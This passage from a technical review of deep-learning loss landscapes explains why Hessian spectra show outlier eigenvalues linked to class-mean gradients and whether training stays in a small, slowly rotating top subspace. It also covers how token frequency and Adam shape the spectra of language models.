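After tracing the outliers to G, he decomposed G for a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10 with 136 images per class. He plotted the logarithms of the eigenvalues because the small group is hard to see on a linear scale.

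- Without the class means, the C outliers disappeared.
- Without the cross-class spread, a sparse "mini-bulk" disappeared.
- Without the spread within classes, the main bulk disappeared.
- Removing the average gradients with correct labels had no visible effect.

The mini-bulk in this experiment was below the main bulk, although in Papyan's general pattern it lies above it. Its position depends on the training run. More epochs moved the cross-class and within-class groups apart, while more images per class made them merge. A count of outliers above the bulk may therefore include the cross-class group in one network and exclude it in another.

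The disappearance of the outliers is informative only because Papyan built the removed piece from class averages. Had he built it from the top C eigenvectors, removing it would have removed the top C eigenvalues of any matrix. In his 2019 paper, he tested how well the class averages predict the outliers across three architectures and three datasets, at a range of sample sizes. The C eigenvalues computed from the class averages were usually close to the top C eigenvalues of G. They can't be larger, because the other pieces of G only add curvature.

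Papyan attributes the largest outlier to the global mean, but the evidence for this is less direct because the knockouts he plots remove all the class means together. Those knockouts support the total of C outliers better than the split into 1 and C − 1.

Knockouts also only locate the outliers within the matrix. They don't explain why the gradients of a class have a large mean.

### A small share of the variance

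Class means can produce outlier eigenvalues even when they account for a minority of the variation between gradients. Suppose three classes have mean gradients that, after subtracting their common average, have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart in a plane. Their second moment, (1/3) Σ v_c v_cᵀ, has two eigenvalues of 0.5. If gradients also vary within the classes, with a total variance of 4 spread evenly over 1,000 other directions, each of those directions has an eigenvalue of 0.004. The two outliers are each 125 times as large as the bulk eigenvalues, even though the bulk has four times their total variance.

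If the variance of 4 were spread over only eight directions, each would have an eigenvalue of 0.5, and the class means would no longer stand out. Papyan similarly notes that when the class means are too small to produce outliers, they are still present but can't be detected from the eigenvalues. He also expects no division into bulk and outliers when there are more classes than features in a layer.

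### Why gradients cluster

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, measured how similar logit gradients are across examples. Gradients of the same logit had a high average cosine similarity whatever the class of the examples, and a slightly higher one when the examples belonged to that logit's class. Gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular. These patterns held in fully connected and convolutional networks, with ReLU and tanh units, on several datasets, and before and after training.

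They then built a random model with only this property. Each logit k has its own random vector c_k, and its gradient on any example is c_k plus random noise. They used ten classes, 300 examples and 1,000 parameters, and set the noise to 0.7 times the length of c_k, which gave a similarity of 0.67, close to that of real networks. The model's Hessian had a bulk and C − 1 outliers. The model also reproduced the rise and fall of the top eigenvalue during training. Curvature rises at first because the logit gradients get longer, but increasingly confident predictions eventually shrink Sᵢ fast enough to outweigh this growth.

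The model uses no images and assumes no particular architecture, so clustered logit gradients are enough to produce outliers. Fort and Ganguli found the clusters in untrained networks too, so some of this structure comes from having separate output units rather than from learning.

In a trained network, the labels matter as well. In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied the Hessian blocks for single layers. They found a gap after about C eigenvalues at initialisation and after training on true labels, but not after training on random labels. The networks trained on random labels still had ten outputs and ten labels, so neither number is enough to produce the outliers in a trained network. Examples that share a label probably also need to resemble one another, so that the network can treat them alike. The cluster experiments by Sagun, Evci and colleagues could not separate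 these possibilities.

Papyan found that in a VGG16 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the cross-class means clustered first by would-be class and later by true class. The switch came around epoch 10 in the VGG16 and epoch 18 in the ResNet50. These epochs are approximate because he judged the clustering from two-dimensional maps of ten randomly chosen classes.

A possible explanation for this comes from the last layer, where an extended gradient is the product of the error vector pᵢ − y_c′ and the feature vector hᵢ that enters the layer. Early in training, the predictions pᵢ and features hᵢ differ little between classes, so the gradients differ mainly in the would-be label y_c′. Later, both the predictions and the features depend strongly on the true class.

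The gradient for the weights of an earlier layer is also a product of the layer's input features and an error backpropagated from the output. Papyan measured both in eight-layer fully connected networks and found that the class means of the features and of the errors stood out more clearly in layers closer to the output. This suggests that class clustering in the gradients is strongest in the later layers.

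ReLU units add another source of similarity. Their outputs are never negative, so a layer's input features have a large average over all examples. Wu and colleagues found that this average contributed about 12 times as much as the largest direction of variation around it, although the ratio ranged from 2 to 30 across layers. One shared feature direction therefore multiplies the errors of nearly all the examples. As a result, the large eigenvalues of the layer's Hessian are roughly those of a much smaller matrix, the Hessian with respect to the layer's outputs. Wu and colleagues proved that, for random two-layer networks on random data, this smaller matrix has an approximate rank of C − 1.

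This also helps to explain the effect of batch normalisation, which subtracts the average. When Wu and colleagues trained networks with it, the outliers became weaker. Papyan gives a similar explanation but adds that batch normalisation pushes the outliers towards the bulk without removing them completely.

### Neural collapse

Late in training, the clustering can become almost complete. In neural collapse, the last-layer features of each class shrink to their class mean, and the means spread out symmetrically. Deep neural collapse is the same process in earlier layers. In *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, Garrod and Keating (2024) calculated the Hessian of a layer in this state using an unconstrained features model, which treats the features entering the last few layers as free variables.

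In Garrod and Keating's model, the outlier eigenvectors are built from products of class means in neighbouring layers. With cross-entropy loss and ten classes, one eigenvalue equals β, nine equal 0.9β and 71 equal 0.1β, where β is a common scale. These are Papyan's three groups, except that the largest eigenvalue is only slightly larger than the next nine, whereas he found it far above them. The total of 81 is also lower than his. Garrod and Keating attribute the lower total to their linear layers, because ReLU features can make the class means span one more dimension.

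With squared loss, by contrast, all C² outliers are equal, so no group of C stands apart. This agrees with the softmax argument, because Sᵢ is then the identity and each class contributes C equally steep directions. If a network has not fully collapsed, a large shared average in the features could still make C of the C² directions much steeper than the rest. That may be why Sagun, Bottou and LeCun saw similar spectra with both losses in their small networks.

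Garrod and Keating tested the predicted eigenvectors in a ResNet-20 with extra fully connected layers, trained on MNIST. The predictions were wrong at initialisation but became accurate early in training. Garrod and Keating conclude that deep neural collapse is the source of the low-dimensional structure, but this is too strong as a general claim because Wu and colleagues found a gap after about C eigenvalues in untrained networks. Collapse more likely sharpens an existing structure and determines its final form.

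### C − 1, C or more

In the three-class example, the class means sum to zero, so they span only two directions and give two outliers. If all three means also share a component perpendicular to their plane, there is a third outlier, equal to the square of that component's length.

| Length of the shared component | Outlier eigenvalues | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | C − 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | C |
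| 2 | 4, 0.5, 0.5 | C, with one far out |

The count depends partly on which matrix a paper studies. The gradient covariance has the mean gradient subtracted, so if the classes are the same size, the class means can give it at most C − 1 outliers. G is a second moment, with no mean subtracted, so it can have C outliers. Papyan attributes the outliers in G to this lack of centring, but subtracting one overall mean would remove at most one of them. Removing the others requires subtracting each class's own mean.

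The shared component in G also depends on the state of training. When a network is confident, Papyan's class means, weighted by their share in G, add up to roughly minus the full gradient. If the full gradient were zero, the weighted means would nearly cancel, leaving C − 1 outliers. However, on data that the network fits perfectly, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, because scaling up the logits always lowers the loss. The full gradient can then stay comparable in size to the contributions of single classes, in which case the C-th outlier remains.

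Fort and Ganguli's random model gives C − 1 outliers for a different reason, which is that all its examples share the same average logit gradients. The rows of every Sᵢ sum to zero, so the clustered part of the model's Hessian has rank at most C − 1, whatever the lengths of these averages. This casts doubt on Fort and Ganguli's claim that the model can produce C outliers if the lengths differ. Clustering can produce a C-th outlier only if the logit gradients also depend on the class of the example, as they do in real networks.

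Larger outlier counts include the cross-class group. For cross-entropy, the class and cross-class means together can produce at most C(C − 1) outliers, or 90 with ten classes. This bound is often quoted as roughly C².

### Changing a network along its outlier directions

If the outliers reflect differences between classes, moving the weights along the corresponding eigenvectors should help some classes and harm others. In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) used this to even out a trained classifier's accuracy across classes. Their network was a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 84.9% overall, but ranged from 68.6% for cats to 93.1% for ships.

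They moved the weights a small distance forwards and backwards along each of nine leading eigenvectors and recorded how the accuracy of each class changed. They then searched for a combination of moves that would raise accuracy on the weak classes without lowering it on the strong ones, and repeated the procedure. They used half of the 10,000 test images to choose the changes and the other half to measure the results. The standard deviation of accuracy across classes fell from 8.57 to 5.52 percentage points. Accuracy on cats rose by 7.5 points, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Two methods that retrain the network with a reweighted loss reduced the standard deviation by less than one point.

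The eigenvectors did not correspond to single classes. Moving along the leading one improved results for cats, frogs and dogs and worsened them for planes and horses. One would expect this if the eigenvectors are combinations of class means. The method worked much less well on CIFAR-100, where changes along 45 of the 99 expected directions reduced the standard deviation by only 1.6%.

Vigna and Bontemps expected nine outliers on CIFAR-10 but found eight clear ones, with eigenvalues from 828.6 down to 20.5. The ninth eigenvalue was about zero, and the tenth was −1.1. They interpret the ninth as the direction of the global mean, which they expect to be weak. This conflicts with Papyan's account, in which the global mean produces the largest outlier.

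Their measurement is too coarse to settle the number of outliers. They used a single ten-step Lanczos run, which can return only ten eigenvalue estimates and, by the λ₁/m² rule of thumb, could miss an outlier smaller than about 8. They also computed the Hessian on only 128 images. The subspace of the nine leading directions differed by an average angle of 24 degrees from the one computed on 512 images, and the largest eigenvalue varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs.

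Vigna and Bontemps also moved the weights in 20 steps perpendicular to the nine directions. The loss changed by less than 0.001, and no class's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. They take this as evidence that information about the classes is concentrated in the nine directions. But they tested only one path through the bulk subspace, which has more than 23 million dimensions, and other directions in it could still affect how well the network classifies.

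## Where the gradient points and whether the leading directions persist

The Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, but training may not move along them. Even if it did, it could still cross a large part of parameter space if those directions changed at every step. The claim that training happens in a tiny subspace therefore requires that the gradient lie mostly in the span of these eigenvectors and that this span stay roughly the same during training. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) reported evidence for both in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*.

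### The share of the gradient in the top subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues used SGD to train a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. During training, they computed the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set and recorded the alignment by squared length, with k = C = 10. In all three networks, the alignment started low and rose to nearly 1 early in training.

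In the MNIST network, the 20 leading eigenvectors held 0.20 of the gradient's squared length before training and 0.94 after 50 steps with batches of 64 images, about 5% of one pass through the data. Of that 0.94, the top ten held 0.93 and the next ten 0.01. The initial 0.20 was already far above chance, because the network has about 90,000 parameters and a random direction would have only about 0.0002 of its squared length in 20 given directions. This fits Fort and Ganguli's finding that logit gradients cluster even before training.

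The gradient was spread over the ten leading eigenvectors and did not converge to any one of them. These figures are for the gradient over all the training data, while each SGD step uses the gradient of a small batch. Batch noise can have a large total variance in the bulk, so a single update can be much less aligned with the leading eigenvectors than the full gradient is.

### A cheaper test

Finding ten eigenvectors takes many Hessian-vector products. To cover more cases, Gur-Ari and colleagues used a quantity that needs only one, the cosine of the angle between g and Hg:

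overlap(g, Hg) = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖).

Multiplying the gradient g by the Hessian H enlarges its components along high-curvature directions relative to the rest. This changes the direction of g a lot if g lies mostly in the bulk with a small component in the top subspace, and much less if g is already in the top subspace.

They estimated the overlap for a vector whose components along the top k eigenvectors are equally large with random signs as Σλᵢ / √(k Σλᵢ²). If the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 2, …, k, this approaches √(3/4) ≈ 0.87 for large k. A random vector in the whole parameter space had a negligible overlap in their tests.

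They trained each model for a few epochs and averaged the overlap over the last 1,000 steps:

| Data | Model | Variation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softmax regression (no hidden layers) | none | 0.96 |
| MNIST | fully connected | smooth activation function | 0.96 |
| MNIST | fully connected | learning rate 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | fully connected | batches of 256 instead of 64 | 0.97 |
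| MNIST | fully connected | random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | dropout, batch normalisation and an extra dense layer | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | Adam instead of SGD | 0.89 |
| Noisy sine curve | fully connected | regression | 0.99 |

A high value of this overlap suggests strong alignment but does not prove it. If the bulk eigenvalues were exactly zero, the squared alignment would be at least the square of the overlap, so overlaps of 0.96 and 0.86 would guarantee squared alignments of at least about 0.92 and 0.74. But real bulk eigenvalues are not zero, and a gradient along a single bulk eigenvector with a small positive eigenvalue also has an overlap of 1.

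Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured the alignment directly in six of the nine cases, and it rose quickly and stayed high. They did not measure it directly for the CIFAR-10 network with random labels, the one with batch normalisation or the regression task. Of these three, the batch-normalised case is the least certain, because Ghorbani and colleagues found much weaker alignment with batch normalisation. The result for Adam also needs a caveat, because Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately, so its updates can point away from the top subspace even when the gradient lies in it.

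Gur-Ari and colleagues also changed the labels to see what sets the number of large eigenvalues. When they labelled the MNIST digits only as odd or even, they found two large eigenvalues, although the images still formed ten natural groups. When they shuffled the ten labels at random, they still found ten. The shuffled-label result seems to conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, who found no gap after C eigenvalues in networks trained on random labels. However, Wu and colleagues studied the Hessian blocks of single layers, while Gur-Ari and colleagues studied the whole Hessian. The odd-even result is clearer than the shuffled-label one, and it suggests that the number of large eigenvalues depends more on the labels than on the natural groups in the data.

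### How long the top subspace lasts

To compare the top subspaces at an earlier step and a later one, Gur-Ari and colleagues used the subspace overlap, written as

(1/k) Σᵢ ‖Π₁vᵢ‖²,

where v₁ to v_k are the later eigenvectors and Π₁ projects onto the earlier subspace. Each term is the share of a later eigenvector's squared length that lies in the earlier subspace.

After about 100 steps, the subspace spanned by the top ten eigenvectors still overlapped substantially with its later versions, even over intervals much longer than the training up to that point. The overlap for the next ten eigenvectors fell quickly, no matter how late in training the comparison started.

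Gur-Ari and colleagues then varied the number of dimensions. In the MNIST network and the ResNet-18, the average overlap was roughly constant up to nine dimensions and fell steadily from ten onwards, as expected if nine directions persist and the others keep changing. If nine directions were fixed and the rest were replaced entirely, the overlap would be 9/10 for ten dimensions and 9/20 for 20. They note that the result therefore fits C − 1 persistent directions better than C, a distinction they could not make from their eigenvalue plots.

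Individual eigenvectors can rotate even when the subspace they span is stable. Gur-Ari and colleagues saw them sometimes rotate quickly within the top subspace. Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, saw the same in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST with full-batch gradients and a learning rate that repeatedly pushed it past the stability limit. During each burst of instability, the leading eigenvectors gradually turned away from their earlier directions. They kept diverging after the burst ended, but the subspace of the top three stayed similar. A low-dimensional summary of training should therefore track the whole subspace, because the "first eigenvector" at one step may be a mixture of several at another.

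Persistence also seems to depend on the learning rate. *The instabilities of large learning rate training* (2023) compares Hessians from different points in training runs and finds that they stay similar for shorter stretches of training when the learning rate is large.

### Rotation per unit of distance

Liao and Kyrillidis object that a high overlap between nearby checkpoints may only show that the parameters have hardly moved. If the third derivatives of the loss are bounded, a small displacement changes the Hessian only slightly. The Davis–Kahan theorem then limits how far the top subspace can rotate if a gap separates its eigenvalues from the rest. The loss of overlap is at most proportional to the squared distance between the checkpoints, so a small enough learning rate can bring the overlap arbitrarily close to 1.

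This objection is weaker against the original experiments, because Gur-Ari and colleagues compared steps that were far apart. Their second group of ten eigenvectors also lost its overlap while the parameters moved the same distance, so small steps alone cannot explain why the first group kept its overlap and the second did not. But training often slows as the loss converges, so the parameters can move little even over a long interval.

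Liao and Kyrillidis therefore divide the change in the subspace by the distance that the parameters moved:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖.

The square root makes the numerator proportional to distance for small moves. If the overlap falls to 0.99 while the parameters move by 0.1, the instability is 1. If the parameters move by 1 and the overlap falls to the same value, the instability is 0.1.

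This measure can mislead in the opposite way. The numerator can't exceed 1, so a very large move gives a low instability even if the subspace has changed completely. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore call a subspace stable only if its overlap is high and its instability is low. There is no natural threshold for "low", so instability is useful mainly for comparing subspaces of different dimensions in the same network.

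They trained three networks, four times each, with plain SGD at a constant learning rate:

- a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, on 10,000 MNIST images
- a two-layer convolutional network, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images
- a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images

The experiments compared consecutive checkpoints, 100 steps apart on MNIST and 300 on CIFAR-10, for subspaces of 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 dimensions. In the first two networks, almost every subspace had near-perfect overlap, but only the nine-dimensional one also had consistently low instability, so overlap alone would not have distinguished it from most of the others.

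Liao and Kyrillidis suggest that a subspace with fewer than nine dimensions includes only part of the stable group of eigenvectors, so rotation within the group moves some of them in and out of the subspace. A subspace with more than nine dimensions includes unstable bulk directions. This explains why C − 1 dimensions work better than slightly fewer or slightly more, and it agrees with the break that Gur-Ari and colleagues found over longer intervals.

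The batch-normalised network had an overlap near 1 between consecutive checkpoints, but its instability never settled at a low value, even for nine dimensions. The gap between the outliers and the bulk had also disappeared. These results agree with Ghorbani and colleagues' evidence that batch normalisation weakens the outliers, but the network also had an extra layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalisation.

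This network's absolute instability is also hard to compare with the other two networks', because batch normalisation makes the scale of the weights, and so the distance moved, partly arbitrary. Gur-Ari and colleagues did find persistence in a ResNet-18, a design that normally includes batch normalisation. Batch normalisation probably makes persistence less reliable without ruling it out.

### The gradient covariance shares the leading directions

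In the two networks with a stable top subspace, Liao and Kyrillidis found that the gradient covariance also had C − 1 clear outlier eigenvalues. Its top subspace nearly matched the Hessian's and was also most stable at nine dimensions. SGD noise is therefore strongest in roughly the same directions in which curvature is strongest.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, found that the Hessian and the gradient second moment were not aligned at the start of training but soon reached a very high cosine. They took measurements only every 75,000 steps, so the timing is imprecise. The cosine treats each matrix as one long vector of entries, which gives the largest eigenvalues the most weight. They used five small architectures and three datasets, and shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly.

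They also found that the second moment was larger overall than the Hessian, although it should become the smaller of the two once a network fits its data confidently. Confident mistakes could account for this. If a network gives the correct class a probability near zero, the example has a large gradient but adds little curvature to G.

The Hessian and the gradient covariance also agree more closely in direction than in size. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that the two cannot be universally proportional, because multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but the covariance by 100. The usual argument for proportionality also fails, because it requires the model to assign a probability of exactly 1 to every training label, which a softmax classifier can't do with finite weights.

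Zhang and colleagues wrote the covariance of a convolutional network in terms of the top 100 eigenvectors of its Hessian. If the two matrices had the same eigenvectors, the off-diagonal entries would be zero. After rescaling the diagonal to 1, the off-diagonal entries had an average size of 0.066, compared with about 0.2 for a randomly rotated covariance. The two sets of eigenvectors therefore match approximately.

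Within single fully connected layers, one study found that the gradient variance along a Hessian eigenvector grows roughly as its eigenvalue to the power γ, with γ between 1 and 2. The proposed explanation is that the Hessian is the average of the Hessians of single examples, while the gradient covariance behaves like the average of their squares. If one direction is steeper than another because more examples curve along it, both averages grow by the same factor and γ is 1, whereas γ is 2 if every example curves more strongly. The measured γ was near 1 for squared loss and above 1 for cross-entropy. With γ = 1.5, a direction with 1% of another's curvature has only 0.1% of its gradient variance, so the covariance is concentrated in fewer directions than the Hessian.

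The match largely disappears further down the spectrum. In *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers*, Liu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) tested three weight matrices in a small transformer trained with squared loss to classify the sentiment of sentences. They report overlaps of 0.75 to 0.90 for the top five directions and about 0.1 for directions 180 to 200. These are square roots of the usual overlap. On the scale used by Gur-Ari and colleagues, they are 0.56 to 0.80 and about 0.01. Each matrix has 4,096 weights, so chance would give 0.005 for directions 180 to 200. But the gradient second moment was estimated from only 200 batches, so these directions are almost the last that the estimate can contain and probably reflect sampling noise. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the match among the top directions than for the mismatch further down.

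### Class-mean gradients span the top subspace

A simple set of vectors nearly spans both top subspaces. Let g_c be the class-mean gradient of class c and n_c the number of examples in that class. Liao and Kyrillidis split the gradient covariance into variation between classes and variation within them:

covariance = Σ_c (n_c/n)(g_c − g)(g_c − g)ᵀ + average covariance within classes.

The centred class means g_c − g span at most C − 1 dimensions. In the two stable networks, the overlap between their span and the covariance's top nine directions stayed very close to 1 throughout training, and those nine directions nearly matched the Hessian's top nine. In the batch-normalised network, the overlap with the Hessian's top nine directions was only about 0.6.

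Liao and Kyrillidis proved that, before centring, the class-mean gradients span nearly the same subspace as the class means in Papyan's decomposition if the variation within classes is small compared with those means. Centring then removes one dimension. In their networks, the gradients from different classes mostly cancelled, which made the full gradient g much shorter than the class means, so the lost dimension was weak.

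The link to class means also makes part of the gradient's alignment with the top eigenvectors automatic. The full gradient is a weighted average of the uncentred class means, so it always lies in their C-dimensional span. If the top C eigenvectors spanned the same space, the alignment would be exactly 1 at every point in training.

The full gradient need not lie in the span of the centred class-mean gradients. Suppose two equally large classes have mean gradients (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). The full gradient is (0, 0.1), and the centred means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the gradient is perpendicular to their span. An alignment measured with C directions, one per class, as Gur-Ari and colleagues did, can therefore depend heavily on the last direction.

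### Why a gap slows the rotation

Liao and Kyrillidis used the centred class means to explain why the top subspace turns slowly. They analysed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move with velocity −g. The class-mean gradient g_c therefore changes at the rate −H_c g, where H_c is the Hessian over the examples of class c, and the full gradient changes at the rate −Hg. Only the components of these changes that lie outside the span of the centred means can rotate it.

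If P is the projection onto the span, the bound is

‖dP/dt‖² ≤ (4/σ²) [ (C − 1)‖(I − P)Hg‖² + Σ_c ‖(I − P)H_c g‖² ],

where the sum runs over C − 1 classes. The factor σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the centred means of these classes. It is small if the means are short or nearly linearly dependent, and the span then turns more easily.

The eigenvalue gap enters through (I − P)H. If the curvature outside the span is at most ε and no class has negative curvature, the norm of (I − P)H is at most 2√(ε‖H‖), where ‖H‖ is the sharpness. When ε is 1/10,000 of the sharpness, this bound is 2% of the sharpness. A similar bound holds for each class, and negative curvature weakens both bounds. In the two stable networks, the terms in the bracket were much smaller than σ after early training.

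The result shows that a wide gap is enough to slow the rotation under these conditions, but it doesn't explain why the gap appears. It is about the span of the class means, and only the measured overlap connects that span to the Hessian's eigenvectors. Liao and Kyrillidis leave open the theoretical reason for this connection. Gradient flow has neither batch noise nor overshooting, so the bound doesn't directly cover training at the edge of stability, where Wang and Roberts saw the eigenvectors rotate.

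### From alignment to learning

Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred from alignment and persistence that learning may happen in the top subspace. Their argument uses only the first-order change in the loss. A gradient step −ηg reduces the loss by about η‖g‖², and the projected step −ηΠg reduces it by about η‖Πg‖². The ratio of the second reduction to the first is the squared alignment, so if the squared alignment is 0.93, the projected step should achieve 93% of the decrease.

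Gur-Ari and colleagues write that learning "may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace" if the linear approximation holds, although the paper's title states this conclusion as a fact. They also warn that repeatedly projecting the updates could change the spectrum or cause the top subspace to "unfreeze", and they call for further study.

The linear approximation is weakest in exactly the directions that matter here. Including the second-order term, a gradient step changes the loss along eigenvector uᵢ by

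−η(uᵢ·g)² (1 − ηλᵢ/2).

When λᵢ reaches 2/η, the decrease along that direction is zero, however large the gradient is. Above 2/η, the loss along it rises.

The two-parameter valley L = 50a² + ½b² shows that the gradient can align closely with a direction that contributes nothing to the decrease in loss. If gradient descent starts at a = 0.1 and b = 1 with a learning rate of 0.02, a alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 indefinitely, while b shrinks by 2% per step. After 100 steps, b has fallen to 0.13 and the loss has fallen from 1.0 to 0.51. All of this decrease comes from the flat direction (the b-axis), even though the steep direction (the a-axis) never changes and accounts for at least 99% of the gradient's squared length at every step.

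Whether a projected step lowers the loss depends on the step size as well as the gradient's alignment with the top subspace. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives separate step-size conditions for updates projected onto the top and bulk subspaces. In the projection experiments of *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, training loss stopped falling once updates were confined to the top subspace.

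## Language models, regression and other settings beyond balanced classification

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary, since it predicts the next token at each position in a text. The rule of one outlier eigenvalue per class, which would imply tens of thousands of outliers here, comes from image datasets with similar numbers of examples in each class and usually fewer classes than the network has features in its last layer. In text, some tokens normally occur far more often than others, and the vocabulary is normally larger than the number of last-layer features.

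The bound on the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix G also stops being useful. G has rank at most n(C − 1), and in a language model every predicted token counts as one of the n examples. With 10 million tokens of text and a vocabulary of 8,192, the bound is 82 billion, while a small language model may have only 168 million parameters. G need not have any eigenvalues that are exactly zero, so it can be low-rank only in the looser sense that its eigenvalues have a gap or decay quickly.

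### Unequal token frequencies

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. If 8,192 tokens followed this law exactly, the most frequent one would make up 10% of the text and the rarest about 0.001%. The 68 most frequent tokens would account for half of the text, and the remaining 8,124 for the rest. Together, the rare tokens therefore matter a great deal to the average loss, although each alone hardly affects it.

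Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, worked out what this does to the curvature of a linear softmax classifier, which has one row of weights per class. An example with input x adds p_k(1 − p_k)xxᵀ to the Hessian block for row k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Before training, p_k is 1/C for every example, so all the blocks are equal. Suppose that training then raises the probability of the correct class to p, and that the model gives class k a probability of only about 1/C on examples of other classes. For row k, up to terms of order 1/C,

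gradient ≈ −(1 − p) π_k x̄_k

Hessian block ≈ p(1 − p) π_k M_k

where π_k is the frequency of class k, x̄_k is the mean input of that class, and M_k is the second moment of its inputs. Curvature therefore comes to follow class frequency. In a balanced dataset, all the rows have similar curvature and can form a distinct group of C steep directions. Under Zipf's law, the same directions form a slope, with no obvious place to stop counting. (The formula is reliable only when π_k is well above 1/C, which in the example limits it to the few hundred most frequent tokens.)

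This slope makes plain gradient descent slow. For the simplified loss ½ Σ π_k w_k², with one parameter w_k per class, a learning rate of 1/π₁ solves the most frequent class in one step, but the 1,000th class needs 693 steps to halve its error. A rate above 2/π₁ makes the most frequent class's parameter diverge. In Kunstner and colleagues' experiments with the language model GPT-2 Small, SGD made little or no progress on infrequent tokens, while the optimiser Adam improved on tokens of all frequencies.

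That comparison alone can't separate the effect of token frequencies from other differences between text and images, so they built an unbalanced version of MNIST. They kept the ten digit classes and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, by copying existing images and drawing a small barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half of the data, whereas Adam improved on both halves. Imbalance can therefore slow gradient descent even without text or a transformer. It doesn't when all the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, because the model then learns each example independently and fits every class quickly.

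Kunstner and Bach, in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, place this difficulty in the first and last layers of language models, which have a separate set of weights for each token.

### A head about as large as the vocabulary

Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of a language model's spectrum. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 1,024 features on 3 billion tokens of web text. They chose a small vocabulary of 8,192 so that the embedding and unembedding layers, which convert tokens to features and features to logits, would hold 10% of the parameters, as in many larger models. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, these layers would have held 40%. They trained with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, and computed curvature over 10 million tokens.

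Meterez and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by √ν + ε, where ν is a running average of the parameter's squared batch gradients and ε is a tiny constant. Adam's stability depends on the Hessian after the same division, so they measured four matrices: the raw G and H and their Adam-rescaled versions. Even the raw matrices include fixed per-layer scale factors from the learning-rate scheme, so each layer's contribution to the spectrum depends partly on that scheme.

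In the rescaled matrices, the spectrum split into a head and a tail at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue for batches of 1 and 64 sequences. The eigenvectors in the head lay largely in the unembedding layer, which has one row of weights per token. This is the closest a language model comes to having one outlier per class. The head takes up only 0.005% of the dimensions, but its 8,192 directions far outnumber the nine or ten in the top subspace of an MNIST classifier.

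Papyan had expected no split between bulk and outliers when a layer has fewer features than there are classes. The split appears here even though there are eight times as many tokens as features, possibly because the unembedding layer gives each token its own row. Directions that change different rows are perpendicular in parameter space, even if the tokens' features overlap heavily.

The evidence that vocabulary size determines the size of the spectrum's head is still weaker than the evidence for small classifiers, where Sagun, Evci and colleagues varied the number of clusters. Meterez and colleagues used only one vocabulary size, one architecture and one model size. Repeating the run with half the vocabulary would be a simple and informative test.

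### How batch size changes the head

With batches of 1,024 sequences, the split at 8,192 disappeared from the rescaled spectrum. Meterez and colleagues argue that Adam removes the head completely when gradient noise is low, but only takes the head's square root when the noise is high. They connect this to neural collapse, which they expect to align the unembedding layer's curvature with individual parameters, the only directions Adam can rescale.

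The class-frequency formulas show where the square root could come from. Suppose the curvature and average gradient of token k's row are both proportional to the token's frequency π_k. The variance of the row's batch gradient is also roughly proportional to π_k, because a token that occurs half as often contributes half as many squared gradients. Adam's ν estimates the square of the average gradient plus this variance.

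- In small batches, the variance dominates, so √ν is proportional to √π_k. Dividing a curvature of π_k by this leaves √π_k.
- In very large batches, the squared average dominates, so √ν is proportional to π_k. The division leaves the same curvature for every token.

Under Zipf's law, this would give the following curvatures relative to the most frequent token:

| Frequency rank | Raw | Rescaled, small batches | Rescaled, very large batches |
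|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 8,192 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

Real training runs fall between the last two columns. The calculation also shows that a statement about "the Hessian of a language model" is incomplete without the optimiser and batch size, because the largest eigenvalues can fall off steeply in a network's raw curvature but hardly at all in the curvature that governs its training.

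### A power-law tail

Meterez and colleagues fitted a smooth power law to the tail of the spectrum beyond the head, with an exponent α of about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H. The exponents were the same in the raw and rescaled matrices and did not depend on batch size. When they shifted the spectra to agree at the millionth eigenvalue, the curves for G matched from about the 100,000th to the 10 millionth. Adam's rescaling therefore reshapes the head but only multiplies the tail by a constant. The tail eigenvectors were spread over all layer types, roughly in proportion to their parameter counts.

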